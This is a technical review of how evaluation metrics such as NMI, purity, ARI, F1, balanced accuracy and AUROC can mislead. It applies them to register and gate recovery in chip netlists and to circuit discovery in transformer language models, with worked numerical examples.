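For NMI, the reference entropy has two parts. Identifying a flip-flop's round takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Identifying its register within the round takes another

−(56/120) log₂(56/120) − 2 × (32/120) log₂(32/120) = 1.53 bits

The reference entropy is therefore 5.53 bits. DANA's groups identify the round and nothing else, so both their entropy and the mutual information are 4 bits:

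NMI = 4 / ½(5.53 + 4) = 0.84

The real netlist has another 56 flip-flops. If they form one register that DANA recovered correctly, purity becomes 0.48 and NMI 0.85, both within 0.01 of the published figures.

If the chip had only one round, the same error would produce a single group and an NMI of 0. For n rounds with the same error in each, the formula is

NMI = 2 log₂ n / (2 log₂ n + 1.53)

| Rounds | Purity | NMI | ARI |
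|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| 64 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.52 |

The error loses 1.53 bits of information regardless of the number of rounds, while the information about rounds keeps growing, so NMI approaches 1 as rounds are added even though the method never separates a key from data. ARI levels off at 0.52 because each new round adds correct and incorrect pairs in the same proportion. Correcting NMI for chance barely helps. AMI is still about 0.83 for 16 rounds because the method tells the rounds apart better than random groups would.

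A high NMI on a repetitive design may mean only that the method separated the repeats. Purity reveals the merge in DES, but it does not detect splits. If a method cut all 48 registers in half, purity would be 1 and NMI 0.92, even though the method had recovered no complete register. The old count of complete words, despite its faults, would reveal the failure at 0 out of 48, as would pair recall at 0.49.

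SHA-3 has the reverse problem, because so much of the design is one register. Suppose for simplicity that the 645 flip-flops outside the 1,600-bit register all belonged to a second register, which the method cut into 20 equal pieces. The reference entropy is only 0.87 bits, and the split adds 1.24 bits to the entropy of the recovered partition. NMI drops to 0.58, although 71% of the flip-flops are grouped exactly right. ARI is 0.84 because the intact register contains most of the pairs. The DES result therefore scores well above this one on NMI but well below it on ARI.

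### Grouping every cell of an FPGA

Nathamuni-Venkatesan and colleagues used NMI to score a harder task, grouping an FPGA's lookup tables (the cells that implement its logic) and other cells as well as its flip-flops. Their method first groups cells that occupy the same small site on the device, then merges nearby sites that contain similar arrangements of cells.

On 13 designs of 153 to 3,607 cells, the average NMI was 0.73 and the average Rand index, which the paper calls accuracy, was 0.97. The authors interpret an NMI of 0.5 or more as a sign that the method has inferred much of the design's hierarchy. That threshold is too low, because a partition into singletons scores well above 0.5 on all four netlists in the first NMI comparison.

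The paper also lists the numbers of correct and incorrect pairs, which is enough to calculate ARI. ARI averages 0.21 and ranges from 0.06 for a graphics accelerator to 0.39 for a memory controller. In any one design, at most 53% of the pairs that the method joined were correct, and it found at most 51% of the pairs that belonged together. Pair counts give extra weight to errors on large groups, but the averages of 0.97 and 0.73 give little indication of these low results.

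The paper also compares its method with a standard graph-clustering algorithm that had no location data and averaged an NMI of 0.48. This suggests that location helps, but NMI favours small groups, and the paper doesn't report how many groups each method returned, so some of the gap may come from group size.

In another test, they synthesized one design with 12 combinations of timing constraints and tool options, and saw no significant effect on NMI or accuracy. Their pair counts show a larger effect. When they set the tool to minimise area, pair recall fell from 14% to 5%, while accuracy stayed at 0.998 and NMI fell from 0.815 to 0.772.

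### Adding the layout of an ASIC

Someone who has imaged a chip to obtain its netlist also knows where each flip-flop sits. *Layout and Dataflow Analysis* (Xu and Pagliarini, 2026) adds this information to DANA. Its method, LADA, stops DANA from merging groups that are far apart or splitting groups that are close together. In a second round, it merges and splits groups based on both location and data flow.

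Xu and Pagliarini kept DANA's two metrics and its name-based reference, and reran DANA on its original nine designs with a different library of standard gates. The averages fell from 0.88 to 0.86 for NMI and from 0.86 to 0.81 for purity. DES and SHA-3 scored almost the same as before, but AES fell from 0.86 to 0.72 for NMI and from 0.65 to 0.26 for purity. Xu and Pagliarini attribute the differences to the library. If they are right, the choice of library can change a score more than many improvements to the recovery method would.

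LADA averaged 0.95 for NMI and 0.90 for purity on the same netlists. SHA-3, RSA and AES account for more than three quarters of the gain in NMI. SHA-3 alone rose from 0.67 to 0.99, while its purity stayed at almost exactly 1, as expected if LADA had rejoined the pieces of the split register. On OpenTitan, NMI rose from 0.928 to 0.934, but purity fell from 0.867 to 0.830 because LADA mixed more flip-flops from different registers. A reader who saw only the NMI scores would have taken this for a small improvement.

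LADA's settings were chosen using these nine designs, so the second test, on 60 other designs, better indicates how it would perform on a new chip. Average NMI rose from 0.871 to 0.896 and purity stayed at 0.778. NMI increased for 37 designs and decreased for 18.

Both methods depend heavily on clock gating, a common way to save power by switching off the clock to registers that don't need to change. The flip-flops of a gated register share a clock wire, which is a strong clue that they belong together. Without clock gating, DANA's averages on the 60 designs fell to 0.525 for NMI and 0.373 for purity, and LADA's fell to 0.574 and 0.370. Both NMI averages are below 0.62, the lowest singleton score in the first NMI comparison. That comparison used different netlists, so this is only a rough guide, but together with the low purity it suggests that both methods were merging registers on a large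 scale. The difference between the methods also varied widely by design, with LADA scoring more than 0.80 lower than DANA on one and 0.73 higher on another.

Xu and Pagliarini found that when LADA lowered NMI on clock-gated designs, usually only one or two registers caused the drop. They consider these registers less interesting because they are typically small. This is debatable, since small registers tend to handle control, as Albartus and colleagues point out, and according to Meade and colleagues, many early hardware Trojans (malicious changes to a chip) targeted the state machines that handle control. Errors in such registers barely change NMI. On a chip with 22,000 flip-flops, mostly in 32-bit registers, merging a 4-bit state register into a neighbour lowers a perfect NMI by less than 0.0001.

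### Comparing scores between papers

NMI gives register recovery a shared score, but there is not yet a body of comparable results. For an AES netlist with 6,720 flip-flops, the published NMI is 0.76 for REBUS and 0.86 for DANA. The REBUS figure is an average over many settings, while the DANA figure comes from a single run. The two papers may also use different groupings of the flip-flops into reference words, so the gap of 0.10 doesn't measure the difference between the methods.

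Progress has also been hard to measure because the methods have changed so much. *A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques* (Xu, Franck and Pagliarini, 2026) traces a shift from manual and structural analysis to graph theory and machine learning. Yet the tests of LADA compare it only with DANA, not with ReBERT, a 2025 method that uses a language model to group bits into words.

Karadağ and colleagues found the same difficulty across the 187 hardware reverse engineering papers they surveyed. Researchers test methods on targets that can't be compared, rely on private datasets and report metrics that don't translate from one method to another. In netlist analysis, they rarely saw a paper compare its numbers with earlier work. They consider the lack of agreed metrics and reference definitions a fundamental problem because reverse engineers have such different goals.

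The survey team also tried to reproduce published results. Only 31 papers claimed to provide code or data, and the team could reproduce at least some key results for seven. Some attempts failed because the program that calculated the evaluation scores was missing. DANA's code and netlists are public, so Xu and Pagliarini could rerun it and find how much its scores depend on clock gating.

Karadağ and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their scoring scripts and use several metrics on shared benchmarks. For partitions, an even simpler step would be to publish the contingency table for each design. Readers could then calculate every score discussed here, including any the paper did not report.

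## Scoring a label for every gate

A label such as "adder" has a fixed meaning, unlike a recovered group, so researchers can check it one gate at a time. *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* (Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes node classification, which labels each gate, from graph classification, which gives a whole circuit one label. An analyst with a flattened netlist needs node classification because the circuits have not yet been separated.

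To get the correct labels, researchers usually synthesize a design with its module boundaries intact, record which module each gate came from, and then flatten the netlist. *Wrong Code, Right Structure* (Cai, Li et al., 2026) describes this procedure in detail.

### Accuracy, F1 and balanced accuracy

One of the test sets for GNN-RE, the gate-labelling method of Alrahis and colleagues, has 815 gates. The published percentages imply that 73 of them belong to adders and 742 to multipliers. GNN-RE labelled all 73 adder gates correctly but called 8 of the multiplier gates adders. The usual scores are then:

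- Accuracy, the share of all gates with the correct label: 807/815 = 99.0%.
- Precision for a class, the share of gates given that label that belong to the class: 73/81 = 90.1% for adders and 734/734 = 100% for multipliers.
- Recall for a class, the share of its gates that received the label: 73/73 = 100% for adders and 734/742 = 98.9% for multipliers.
- F1 for a class, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall): 94.8% for adders and 99.5% for multipliers.
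- Macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores: 97.1%.
- Balanced accuracy, the plain average of the recalls: 99.5%.

Micro-F1 adds up the correct labels, false positives and false negatives of all classes, then calculates a single F1 from the totals. When every gate has exactly one label, each mislabelled gate is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another, so micro-F1 equals accuracy.

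Accuracy gives every gate equal weight, while macro-F1 and balanced accuracy give every class equal weight. In this test set, one adder gate affects balanced accuracy ten times as much as one multiplier gate.

### GNN-RE

GNN-RE is a graph neural network that treats each gate as a node. It starts with 33 numbers describing each gate, which cover whether the gate connects to the circuit's inputs or outputs, how many gates of each type lie within two wires of it, and how many inputs and outputs it has. The network updates each gate's description several times using the descriptions of neighbouring gates, and a final layer then assigns the most likely label.

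Alrahis and colleagues built 37 small designs with 104,727 gates in total and kept 6,538 of the gates for testing. The designs fall into six sets that connect the modules in different ways. In Add-Mul-Mix, for example, two adders feed a multiplier, while in Add-Mul-Comp a comparator selects whether the circuit adds or multiplies. Add-Mul-All pools three of the sets and Interconnected-Modules pools all six. Single-Modules contains unconnected modules. The table gives precision and then recall for each class, in percent.

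| Test set | Gates | Accuracy | Adder | Multiplier | Control | Comparator | Subtractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-Modules | 25,853 | 99.3 | 95.2 / 100 | 100 / 99.3 | – | 98.4 / 98.7 | 87.3 / 97.8 |
| Add-Mul-Mux | 876 | 99.3 | 97.4 / 96.2 | 99.6 / 99.6 | 97.5 / 100 | – | – |
| Add-Mul-Mix | 1,649 | 99.5 | 99.4 / 98.4 | 99.5 / 99.9 | – | – | – |
| Add-Mul-Combine | 815 | 99.0 | 90.1 / 100 | 100 / 98.9 | – | – | – |
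| Add-Mul-All | 3,340 | 97.8 | 88.6 / 97.3 | 99.5 / 98.2 | 95.0 / 88.4 | – | – |
| Add-Mul-Comp | 926 | 99.4 | 94.6 / 100 | 99.9 / 100 | 97.1 / 97.1 | 100 / 89.1 | – |
| Add-Mul-Sub | 1,111 | 98.0 | 86.4 / 93.3 | 99.6 / 99.7 | 90.9 / 98.8 | – | 100 / 92.6 |
| Add-Mul-Comp-Sub | 1,161 | 98.3 | 100 / 100 | 97.4 / 100 | 100 / 91.1 | 100 / 92.9 | 100 / 100 |
| Interconnected-Modules | 6,538 | 98.9 | 97.5 / 96.2 | 99.1 / 99.6 | 94.7 / 97.5 | 100 / 97.4 | 100 / 94.9 |

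The paper's headline figure of 98.82% is the mean of these nine accuracies. Two of the sets combine others, so some designs count three times. The mean also excludes a test on counters, shift registers and state machines, where GNN-RE mislabelled 9 of 72 gates and scored 88%.

Multiplier precision and recall never fall below 97%, but adder precision falls to 86% in Add-Mul-Sub, where 11 of the 81 gates labelled "adder" belong to something else. The most common mistake, at 40% of all errors, is labelling a multiplier gate as an adder. A multiplier works by adding up partial products, so many of its gates perform addition. These labels still count as errors because the reference follows the designer's code, where the gates are part of a multiplier.

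### When most gates share a label

Alrahis and colleagues compared GNN-RE with a support vector machine (SVM), a simpler classifier that used the same 33 numbers for each gate but did not pass information between gates. On Add-Mul-Combine, the SVM had an accuracy of 90.67% and a macro-F1 of 47.55%.

A program that labeled every gate a multiplier would do slightly better, with 742 of the 815 gates correct, an accuracy of 91.0%. Its F1 would be 95.3% for multipliers and 0 for adders, so its macro-F1 would be 47.7%.

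We can work out the SVM's errors from its accuracy and macro-F1. An accuracy of 90.67% means it labeled 739 gates correctly. If a method gets nothing right in one of two classes and has an accuracy of A, its macro-F1 is A/(1 + A). Here that is 0.9067/1.9067 = 47.55%, which matches the published value, and even one correct adder gate would have raised it by more than a point. The SVM therefore missed all 73 adder gates and labeled three multiplier gates as adders.

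| Method on Add-Mul-Combine | Correct gates | Accuracy | Adder recall | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN-RE | 807 | 99.0% | 100% | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| "Multiplier" for every gate | 742 | 91.0% | 0% | 47.7% | 50.0% |
| SVM | 739 | 90.7% | 0% | 47.6% | 49.8% |

Here, a method that ignores the netlist and gives every gate the most common label has an accuracy of 91%. Papers that report accuracy should also give the share of gates in the largest class, for the same reason that papers that report NMI should include the singleton score.

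Accuracy and macro-F1 can also rank versions of one method differently. When Alrahis and colleagues extended each gate's neighbourhood from two wires away to four, micro-F1 rose but macro-F1 fell from 91.8% to 90.5%. The larger neighbourhood improved results for adders and multipliers but worsened them for control blocks, which are so small that it mixed in information from the large modules around them.

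### From gate labels to a circuit label

An analyst who already knows where a module begins and ends can identify it by the most common label among its gates. GNN-RE labelled 89% of the gates in c6288, a standard 16-bit multiplier, as multiplier and 11% as adder. Because most gates have the right label, the circuit counts as correctly identified and scores 100%.

Voting removes most of the differences between results. Before the vote, GNN-RE labelled 87% of the gates correctly in a carry-skip adder and over 99% in a ripple-carry adder, both types of adder missing from its training data. It labelled 94% correctly in a set of circuits with extra gates inserted to disguise their function, and 88% in the sequential circuits. After the vote, accuracy was 100% in all four cases.

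Alrahis and colleagues used voting to compare GNN-RE with earlier neural networks that label whole circuits. The comparison is fair because those methods also start from separated circuits. But a circuit score of 100% does not show how well a method finds the modules in a flattened netlist, which is a harder task.

### Two modules of the same type

Labels do not separate modules of the same type, such as the two subtractors in Add-Mul-Sub designs. GNN-RE labelled 174 of the test set's 188 subtractor gates correctly, but even a perfect labelling would have left the two subtractors merged. Accuracy does not penalise this error, though purity would.

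Components with the same label can sometimes be separated by how their gates are connected. In Add-Mul-Sub, the subtractors meet only at the control logic, so an analyst could look for separate connected pieces among the gates labelled "subtractor". This doesn't work when one adder feeds another, as in a circuit that adds three numbers, because all the gates have the same label and form one connected piece.

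The method is also sensitive to single errors. In a ripple-carry adder, each bit passes a carry to the next. If GNN-RE mislabels the gate that produces a carry in the middle, the analyst may see two small adders instead of one large one, even though the mistake lowers accuracy by only one gate.

Accuracy weights all errors equally, wherever they occur. Suppose a 900-gate multiplier feeds a 100-gate adder, and a method mislabels ten multiplier gates as adder gates, giving an accuracy of 99%. If the ten gates are scattered deep inside the multiplier, the errors are easy to repair from the correct labels around them. But if they lie where the multiplier meets the adder, the recovered adder has the wrong inputs, and a formal check that it performs addition will probably fail.

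A method can reach high accuracy without having to find a boundary between modules. In Add-Mul-Combine, the adder and multiplier share only the circuit's inputs. GNN-RE's graph leaves those inputs out, so the two modules are already disconnected, and a simple search for connected pieces would separate them without any labels. Add-Mul-Mix is a better test because its adders feed the multiplier directly, and GNN-RE still reached 99.5% accuracy on it.

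Some researchers score the recovered region itself. *Functional Matching of Logic Subgraphs* (2025) looks for a known sub-circuit inside a larger netlist and measures overlap with the correct region using intersection over union (IoU) and the Dice score. IoU divides the number of nodes in both regions by the number in at least one of them, and Dice is the F1 of the region's nodes. On one benchmark, the method scored 83.0% on IoU and 90.7% on Dice. Both scores penalise the trivial answer of returning every node, which some competing methods gave. Neither distinguishes errors at the region's edge from errors in the middle, but reporting accuracy separately for gates wired to another module would.

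### Finding the few flip-flops that control a chip

The imbalance between classes is far greater when researchers look for control logic. A chip's controller is often a finite state machine, which steps through a fixed set of states, and a few flip-flops store the current state. Analysts need to find these before they can reconstruct the controller. (The papers on this task call each such flip-flop a state register.)

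*ReIGNN* uses a graph neural network to label flip-flops as state or data. The next state depends on the current one, so every state flip-flop must lie on a feedback loop. *ReIGNN* then relabels as "data" any "state" flip-flop that is not on such a loop. The paper calls recall for state flip-flops sensitivity and recall for data flip-flops specificity.

The headline results, 96.5% balanced accuracy and 97.7% sensitivity, match the averages of three experiments on ten designs. Two of the experiments each used a different way of encoding states as bits, and the third used a mixture of both.

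For an AES encryption core, the paper lists enough counts to calculate the other scores. The core has 2,994 flip-flops, only 15 of which hold the state. The authors synthesized it in four versions and compared ReIGNN with RELIC, an older method that labels a flip-flop as data if the logic feeding it resembles that of enough others. The totals over the four versions are:

| Method on AES | State flip-flops found | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
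|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Data" for every flip-flop | 0 of 60 | 0 | 99.5% | 50.0% | undefined |
| RELIC, best settings | 53 of 60 | 262 | 97.8% | 93.1% | 17% |
| ReIGNN | 58 of 60 | 41 | 99.6% | 98.2% | 59% |

RELIC scores lower on plain accuracy than a program that finds nothing. Balanced accuracy corrects this, but it understates the harm of false alarms because specificity divides their number by almost 3,000 data flip-flops. Ten false alarms in one version lower balanced accuracy by less than 0.2 points, yet they make up about two fifths of the flip-flops that ReIGNN reports to the analyst. On a larger design with 4,172 flip-flops and four state flip-flops, ReIGNN's balanced accuracy of 99.93% implies about six false alarms per version, which is more than the number of state flip-flops it correctly finds.

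*ReIGNN* explains that a missed state flip-flop makes the reconstructed controller wrong, while false alarms make the reconstruction slower. An analyst with time to spare might accept many false alarms to avoid a miss. Reporting sensitivity and precision together would let the analyst judge this trade-off.

Some false alarms come from how the reference defines a state flip-flop. On a serial-port controller, ReIGNN found every state flip-flop but had a balanced accuracy of only 74.6%, because it also labelled counters as state. That corresponds to about 30 false alarms for 10 correct detections. A counter is itself a finite state machine, as the paper acknowledges, but the reference applies the label only to the main controller.

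*RELIC-GNN* (Pan, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does report precision. Its method, first published in Chinese in 2023, summarises the logic feeding each flip-flop as a number and groups flip-flops whose numbers are nearly equal. It labels flip-flops in groups of fewer than four as "state", assuming that data words have at least four bits. On 19 designs, it averaged 100% recall, 30.5% precision and 88.4% accuracy.

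Based on the paper's counts, labeling every flip-flop "data" would average 94.2% accuracy on the same designs, so the reported accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The accuracy column also contains at least one error, since a design with 100% recall and 100% precision is listed at 71.4%. Recall and precision are the more useful results here.

The scores differ widely on the largest design, where 10 of the 113,432 flip-flops hold the state. RELIC-GNN found all 10 with an accuracy of 98.5%, which works out to a balanced accuracy of about 99.2%. Its precision was 0.58%, which means it returned roughly 1,700 flip-flops. This still helps an analyst, who has only 1.5% of the original flip-flops left to check, but accuracy and balanced accuracy don't show how much work remains.

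Pan and colleagues found an average precision of 19.0% for ReIGNN, well below their own method. They could not obtain ReIGNN's code, so they tested their own version, which had a precision of 2.8% on the AES core. The counts in the original ReIGNN study give a precision of 59% on a nearly identical core, which is also well above RELIC-GNN's 22.9%. The two studies used different cell libraries and training designs, so the ranking of the methods remains unclear.

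### Circuits unlike the training data

GNN-RE's high scores come from designs that resemble its training data. *AppGNN* (Bücher, Alrahis and colleagues, 2022) tested it on approximate circuits, which save area and power by allowing small errors in the result. GNN-RE labelled about 98% of the gates correctly in exact adders. In 214 approximate adders produced by an evolutionary algorithm, its accuracy averaged about 53% and was 0% for some circuits.

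AppGNN removes some of the output gates from exact adders, along with the gates that serve only those outputs, and adds the resulting circuits to the training data. This raised accuracy on the evolved adders to 81%. Adding real approximate adders of one simple type, which ignore the lowest bits, gave 89.6%, but an analyst might not have suitable examples.

These results are hard to interpret because each test circuit was a single adder or a single multiplier. Accuracy on a set of adders is the same as recall for adders, and a program that labeled every gate an adder would score 100%. AppGNN's extra training examples were all adders, and it scored 14.2 points lower than GNN-RE on evolved multipliers. The paper doesn't report which labels those multiplier gates received, but labeling more gates as adders would explain both this drop and the gain on adders. The evolved multipliers have five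 times as many gates as the evolved adders, so accuracy over the two sets together probably fell.

In newer tests, Karadağ and colleagues could not reproduce the key results of GNN-RE or AppGNN from the published code and data. Cai and colleagues retrained GNN-RE on its original benchmark with a different cell library and obtained a micro-F1 of 97.1% and a macro-F1 of 90.2%. For the pooled designs, the original paper's figures give a micro-F1 of 98.9% and a macro-F1 of 97.7%, the latter calculated by averaging its five F1 scores. The retrained model's micro-F1 is less than 2 points lower, but its macro-F1 is more than 7 points lower, so most of the difference must lie in the smaller classes.

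They then kept the training data and replaced the test circuits with other designs for the same operations, such as multipliers that add their partial products in a tree. Micro-F1 fell to 92.8%, while macro-F1 hardly changed at 89.6%. They mainly propose training on circuits written by language models. Many of these circuits compute the wrong result, but their netlists resemble those of correct designs. Choosing generated circuits with varied structures raised micro-F1 on the new test circuits to 94.5% and macro-F1 to 93.8%.

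The hardest test used a complete system-on-chip. Cai and colleagues trained GNN-RE on circuits generated from descriptions of one chip and tested it on another, with labels for whole blocks such as the processor core, memory interface and serial port. The best version had a micro-F1 of 84.5% and a macro-F1 of 55.0%, so it labelled most gates correctly but did poorly on some blocks. The paper doesn't give the size of each block, so readers can't compare 84.5% with the score for assigning every gate to the largest block.

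In the same experiment, the better method depends on the choice of average. Training on randomly selected generated circuits gave a micro-F1 of 56.9% and a macro-F1 of 46.4%, while training on rewritten versions of the original circuits gave 63.3% and 43.6%. Rewriting scored higher on micro-F1, which weights every gate equally, but lower on macro-F1, which weights every block equally.

None of these tests covers the optimisation that makes real netlists difficult, which merges logic across module boundaries. Karadağ and colleagues criticise the original evaluation of GNN-RE for using netlists without such merging. Cai and colleagues also keep the boundaries during synthesis and remove them afterwards. Bücher and colleagues optimised their circuits for area, but each circuit had only one module and therefore no internal boundaries. A realistic test would also need to accept two labels for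 a merged gate, but all the scores in this section allow only one.

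## Edge and node overlap with a reference transformer circuit

Each edge of a transformer's computational graph is either inside or outside the reference circuit, and a discovery method either returns it or leaves it out. Researchers can therefore score discovery as binary classification. As in the search for state flip-flops, one class is far larger than the other.

### Counting right and wrong edges

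Suppose a graph has 10,000 edges, 100 of which form the reference circuit. A method returns 280 edges, and 90 of them are in the reference.

| | In the reference | Outside it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned | 90 | 190 | 280 |
| Left out | 10 | 9,710 | 9,720 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The usual scores are:

- True-positive rate (the same as recall): 90/100 = 0.90
- False-positive rate, the share of edges outside the reference that the method returned: 190/9,900 = 0.019
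- Precision: 90/280 = 0.32
- F1: 2 × 90 / (280 + 100) = 0.47
- Jaccard index, or intersection over union: 90/290 = 0.31

Two thirds of the returned edges are wrong, although the first two numbers make the circuit look excellent. The false-positive rate again looks small because it divides the number of wrong edges by the number of edges outside the reference, which is much larger. A precision of 0.32 is still far better than chance, since 280 edges picked at random would include about three from the reference.

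Accuracy is again higher for an empty circuit (99.0%) than for the method's result (98.0%). Structural Hamming distance has the same flaw. It counts the edges that appear in only one of the two circuits, so the method's result has a distance of 190 + 10 = 200 from the reference, while an empty circuit has a distance of 100.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this distance to test CircuitLasso, which predicts each component's activations from those of earlier components and keeps only the strongest links. On 16 synthetic cases and one real task, CircuitLasso matched the structural accuracy of two gradient-based methods with a fraction of the computation. But two methods can tie on this distance even if one finds most of the circuit along with many spurious edges and the other finds very little. Precision and recall would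 distinguish them. The size of the reference would also give readers a baseline, because it equals the distance of an empty circuit.

### From one circuit to a curve

Most discovery methods have a setting that controls how many edges they return. If a method gives every edge a score, lowering the threshold adds edges and never lowers the true-positive or false-positive rate. A ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, from (0, 0), where the method returns nothing, to (1, 1), where it returns everything. The area under the curve, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen reference edge has a higher score than a randomly chosen edge outside the reference, which is 0.5 for random scores.

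The same sweep gives a precision-recall curve, which average precision summarizes in one number. The chance level is the fraction of edges that are in the reference, which is 0.01 in the example.

The two curves are linked by a formula in which r is the reference's share of all edges:

precision = r × TPR / (r × TPR + (1 − r) × FPR)

AUROC does not depend on r. This makes it convenient for comparing graphs of different sizes, but it also means that the same point on a ROC curve can stand for very different circuits. Suppose a method finds every reference edge at a false-positive rate of 0.05. With the graphs and references that Conmy and colleagues used for three language-model tasks, the precision would be:

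| Task | Edges in graph | Reference edges | Wrong edges returned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 32,923 | 1,041 | 1,594 | 40% |
| Docstring | 1,377 | 37 | 67 | 36% |
| Greater-Than | 32,923 | 262 | 1,633 | 14% |

Two rankings can also have the same AUROC but very different edges at the top. In the 10,000-edge graph, suppose one method ranks 495 non-reference edges above all 100 reference edges, and another ranks 95 reference edges first and the other five last. Both have an AUROC of 0.95, but the top 100 edges include no reference edges in the first ranking and 95 in the second. Average precision is 0.09 for the first and 0.95 for the second.

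This happens because AUROC weights every part of the false-positive axis equally. The 280-edge circuit lies only 2% of the way along that axis. Halfway along, a recovered subgraph would contain 4,950 wrong edges, too many for it to count as a circuit. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They do not expect circuits with more than a tenth of the model's edges to matter much for discovery, but such circuits supply most of the points on their curves. Some behavioural scores also average over circuit sizes, including the two in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025).

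For a very sparse reference circuit, precision and recall at a few stated circuit sizes are more informative than AUROC. As a single number for the whole ranking, average precision is better than AUROC, and is best reported with the fraction of all edges that are in the reference circuit.

### The ACDC evaluation

Conmy and colleagues were the source of much later practice in scoring overlap. They compared three methods in 2023:

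- ACDC works backwards from the model's output and removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold.
- Subnetwork Probing (SP) uses gradient descent to learn which nodes it can switch off without changing the output much.
- Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks nodes by a gradient-based estimate of their effect.

To draw the curves, they varied ACDC's threshold, SP's penalty for keeping nodes, and the number of nodes HISP kept.

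ACDC does not rank edges, so each threshold requires a new search, and a larger circuit need not contain a smaller one. Some runs can therefore have both a lower true-positive rate and a higher false-positive rate than others. Conmy and colleagues drew the curve through only the runs that no other run beat, joining them with what they call pessimistic segments. The true-positive rate stays at its previous value until the curve reaches the false-positive rate of the next run, then jumps. This gives no credit for circuits that the method never produced, whereas straight lines between the points would give credit for random mixtures of the two neighbouring results.

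If the 280-edge circuit were the only run, the area would be 0.94 with straight lines and 0.90 × 0.981 = 0.88 with pessimistic segments. With pessimistic segments, a method that returned a random half of the edges and had no other setting would score 0.25 instead of 0.5, because its curve would stay at zero for the first half of the axis and at 0.5 for the second. Pessimistic areas therefore depend partly on how many settings the researchers tried.

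The three language-model references came from published human analyses. In the Docstring task, a small four-layer model has to name the next variable in a Python function's documentation. In indirect object identification (IOI), GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went out, and Mary gave a drink to" with "John". Wang and colleagues had traced IOI to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, arranged in groups such as "name movers", which copy the correct name to the output.

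Conmy and colleagues had to turn this diagram of groups into a list of edges. They connected every head in one group to every head in the groups it feeds, then added the connections between these heads, the MLP layers, the input and the output. This gave a reference of 1,041 edges. Many are included because of the connection rule, so a method that leaves one out has not necessarily missed anything important.

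The main results used resample ablation. All three methods aimed to keep the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence low, a measure of how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's. The areas under the ROC curves were:

| Task | ACDC, edges | SP, edges | HISP, edges | ACDC, nodes | SP, nodes | HISP, nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 | 0.950 | 0.928 | 0.881 |
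| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 | 0.890 | 0.827 | 0.642 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.668 |

ACDC leads on every task here, and the paper calls it the best algorithm overall, but its lead depends on the metric and ablation method. Its edge score on IOI falls from 0.869 to 0.589 when it optimises the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. With zero ablation, it scores 0.539 using KL divergence and 0.447 using logit difference. HISP stays between 0.789 and 0.836 and beats ACDC in three of the four settings. The paper also states that ACDC did best on a compiled model that reverses lists, but its table lists 0.200 for ACDC and 0.577 for HISP.

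The comparison of edge scores is also not quite fair to SP and HISP. Both methods select nodes, and Conmy and colleagues converted each selection into edges by including every edge between two selected nodes. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that this can make a correct ranking impossible, since two nodes may both matter while the edge between them does not. They changed both methods to score edges directly.

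A curve can also look different from the individual circuits that a paper presents. ACDC's 68 edges for Greater-Than cover all five component types, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, so precision is 100%. But the reference has 262 edges, so recall is at most 26%. An IOI circuit from the same paper contains nine heads, all among the 26 in the reference, so its node precision is 100% and its node recall is 35%.

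### The missing negative heads

Some of the heads missing from ACDC's circuits are negative name movers, which Wang and colleagues had found lower the model's score for the correct name. Removing one increases the logit difference, so a search that aims to keep this difference high discards the head. Conmy and colleagues did not recover these heads at any threshold when they optimised logit difference.

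KL divergence should help, because removing a negative head changes the output probabilities even if the answer improves. With this objective, ACDC recovered the negative heads, but only at very small thresholds. At one such threshold it returned 443 edges, including connections to the two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer, then head number). It also returned several heads outside the reference. A researcher would therefore have to accept more apparent false positives to find a known part of the mechanism.

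Missing two of the 26 heads lowers overall node recall by less than eight percentage points, even though those two heads make up an entire functional group. Computing recall separately for each group would have shown that this one was missing.

### CD-T

CD-T, the method introduced in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), does find negative heads. It splits a head's output into its average over a reference set of prompts and the deviation from that average. It follows both parts through the model and measures how large the deviation is, relative to the rest, when it reaches a later component. CD-T starts at the output, selects the most relevant heads, then searches for earlier heads that influence those. For internal components, the measure does not depend on whether an influence is positive or negative, so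 CD-T does not penalise a head for opposing the correct answer.

On Docstring, Greater-Than and IOI, CD-T had an average node AUROC of 97%. It ran in seconds, while ACDC often took hours and scored no better on any task. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each edge, was about as fast as CD-T but scored slightly lower on Greater-Than and IOI. Hsu and colleagues attribute CD-T's advantage to recovering negative heads and the backup heads that support the main name movers.

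The 97% covers only attention heads. Leaving out other components simplifies Greater-Than in particular, because the original analysis attributes the comparison to late MLP layers. The Greater-Than and Docstring references have only eight heads each, so every missed head lowers recall by 12.5 percentage points. The sweep selected between the top 1% and the top 10% of heads at each step, and the area under the rest of the curve depends on how one joins the points.

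The IOI reference also appears to contain an error. The paper's text gives the negative heads as 10.7 and 11.10, but its list of reference heads contains 11.0 in place of 11.10. This may be a typo that never affected the experiment, but if the scoring program used the list as printed, it counted the correct recovery of head 11.10 as a mistake.

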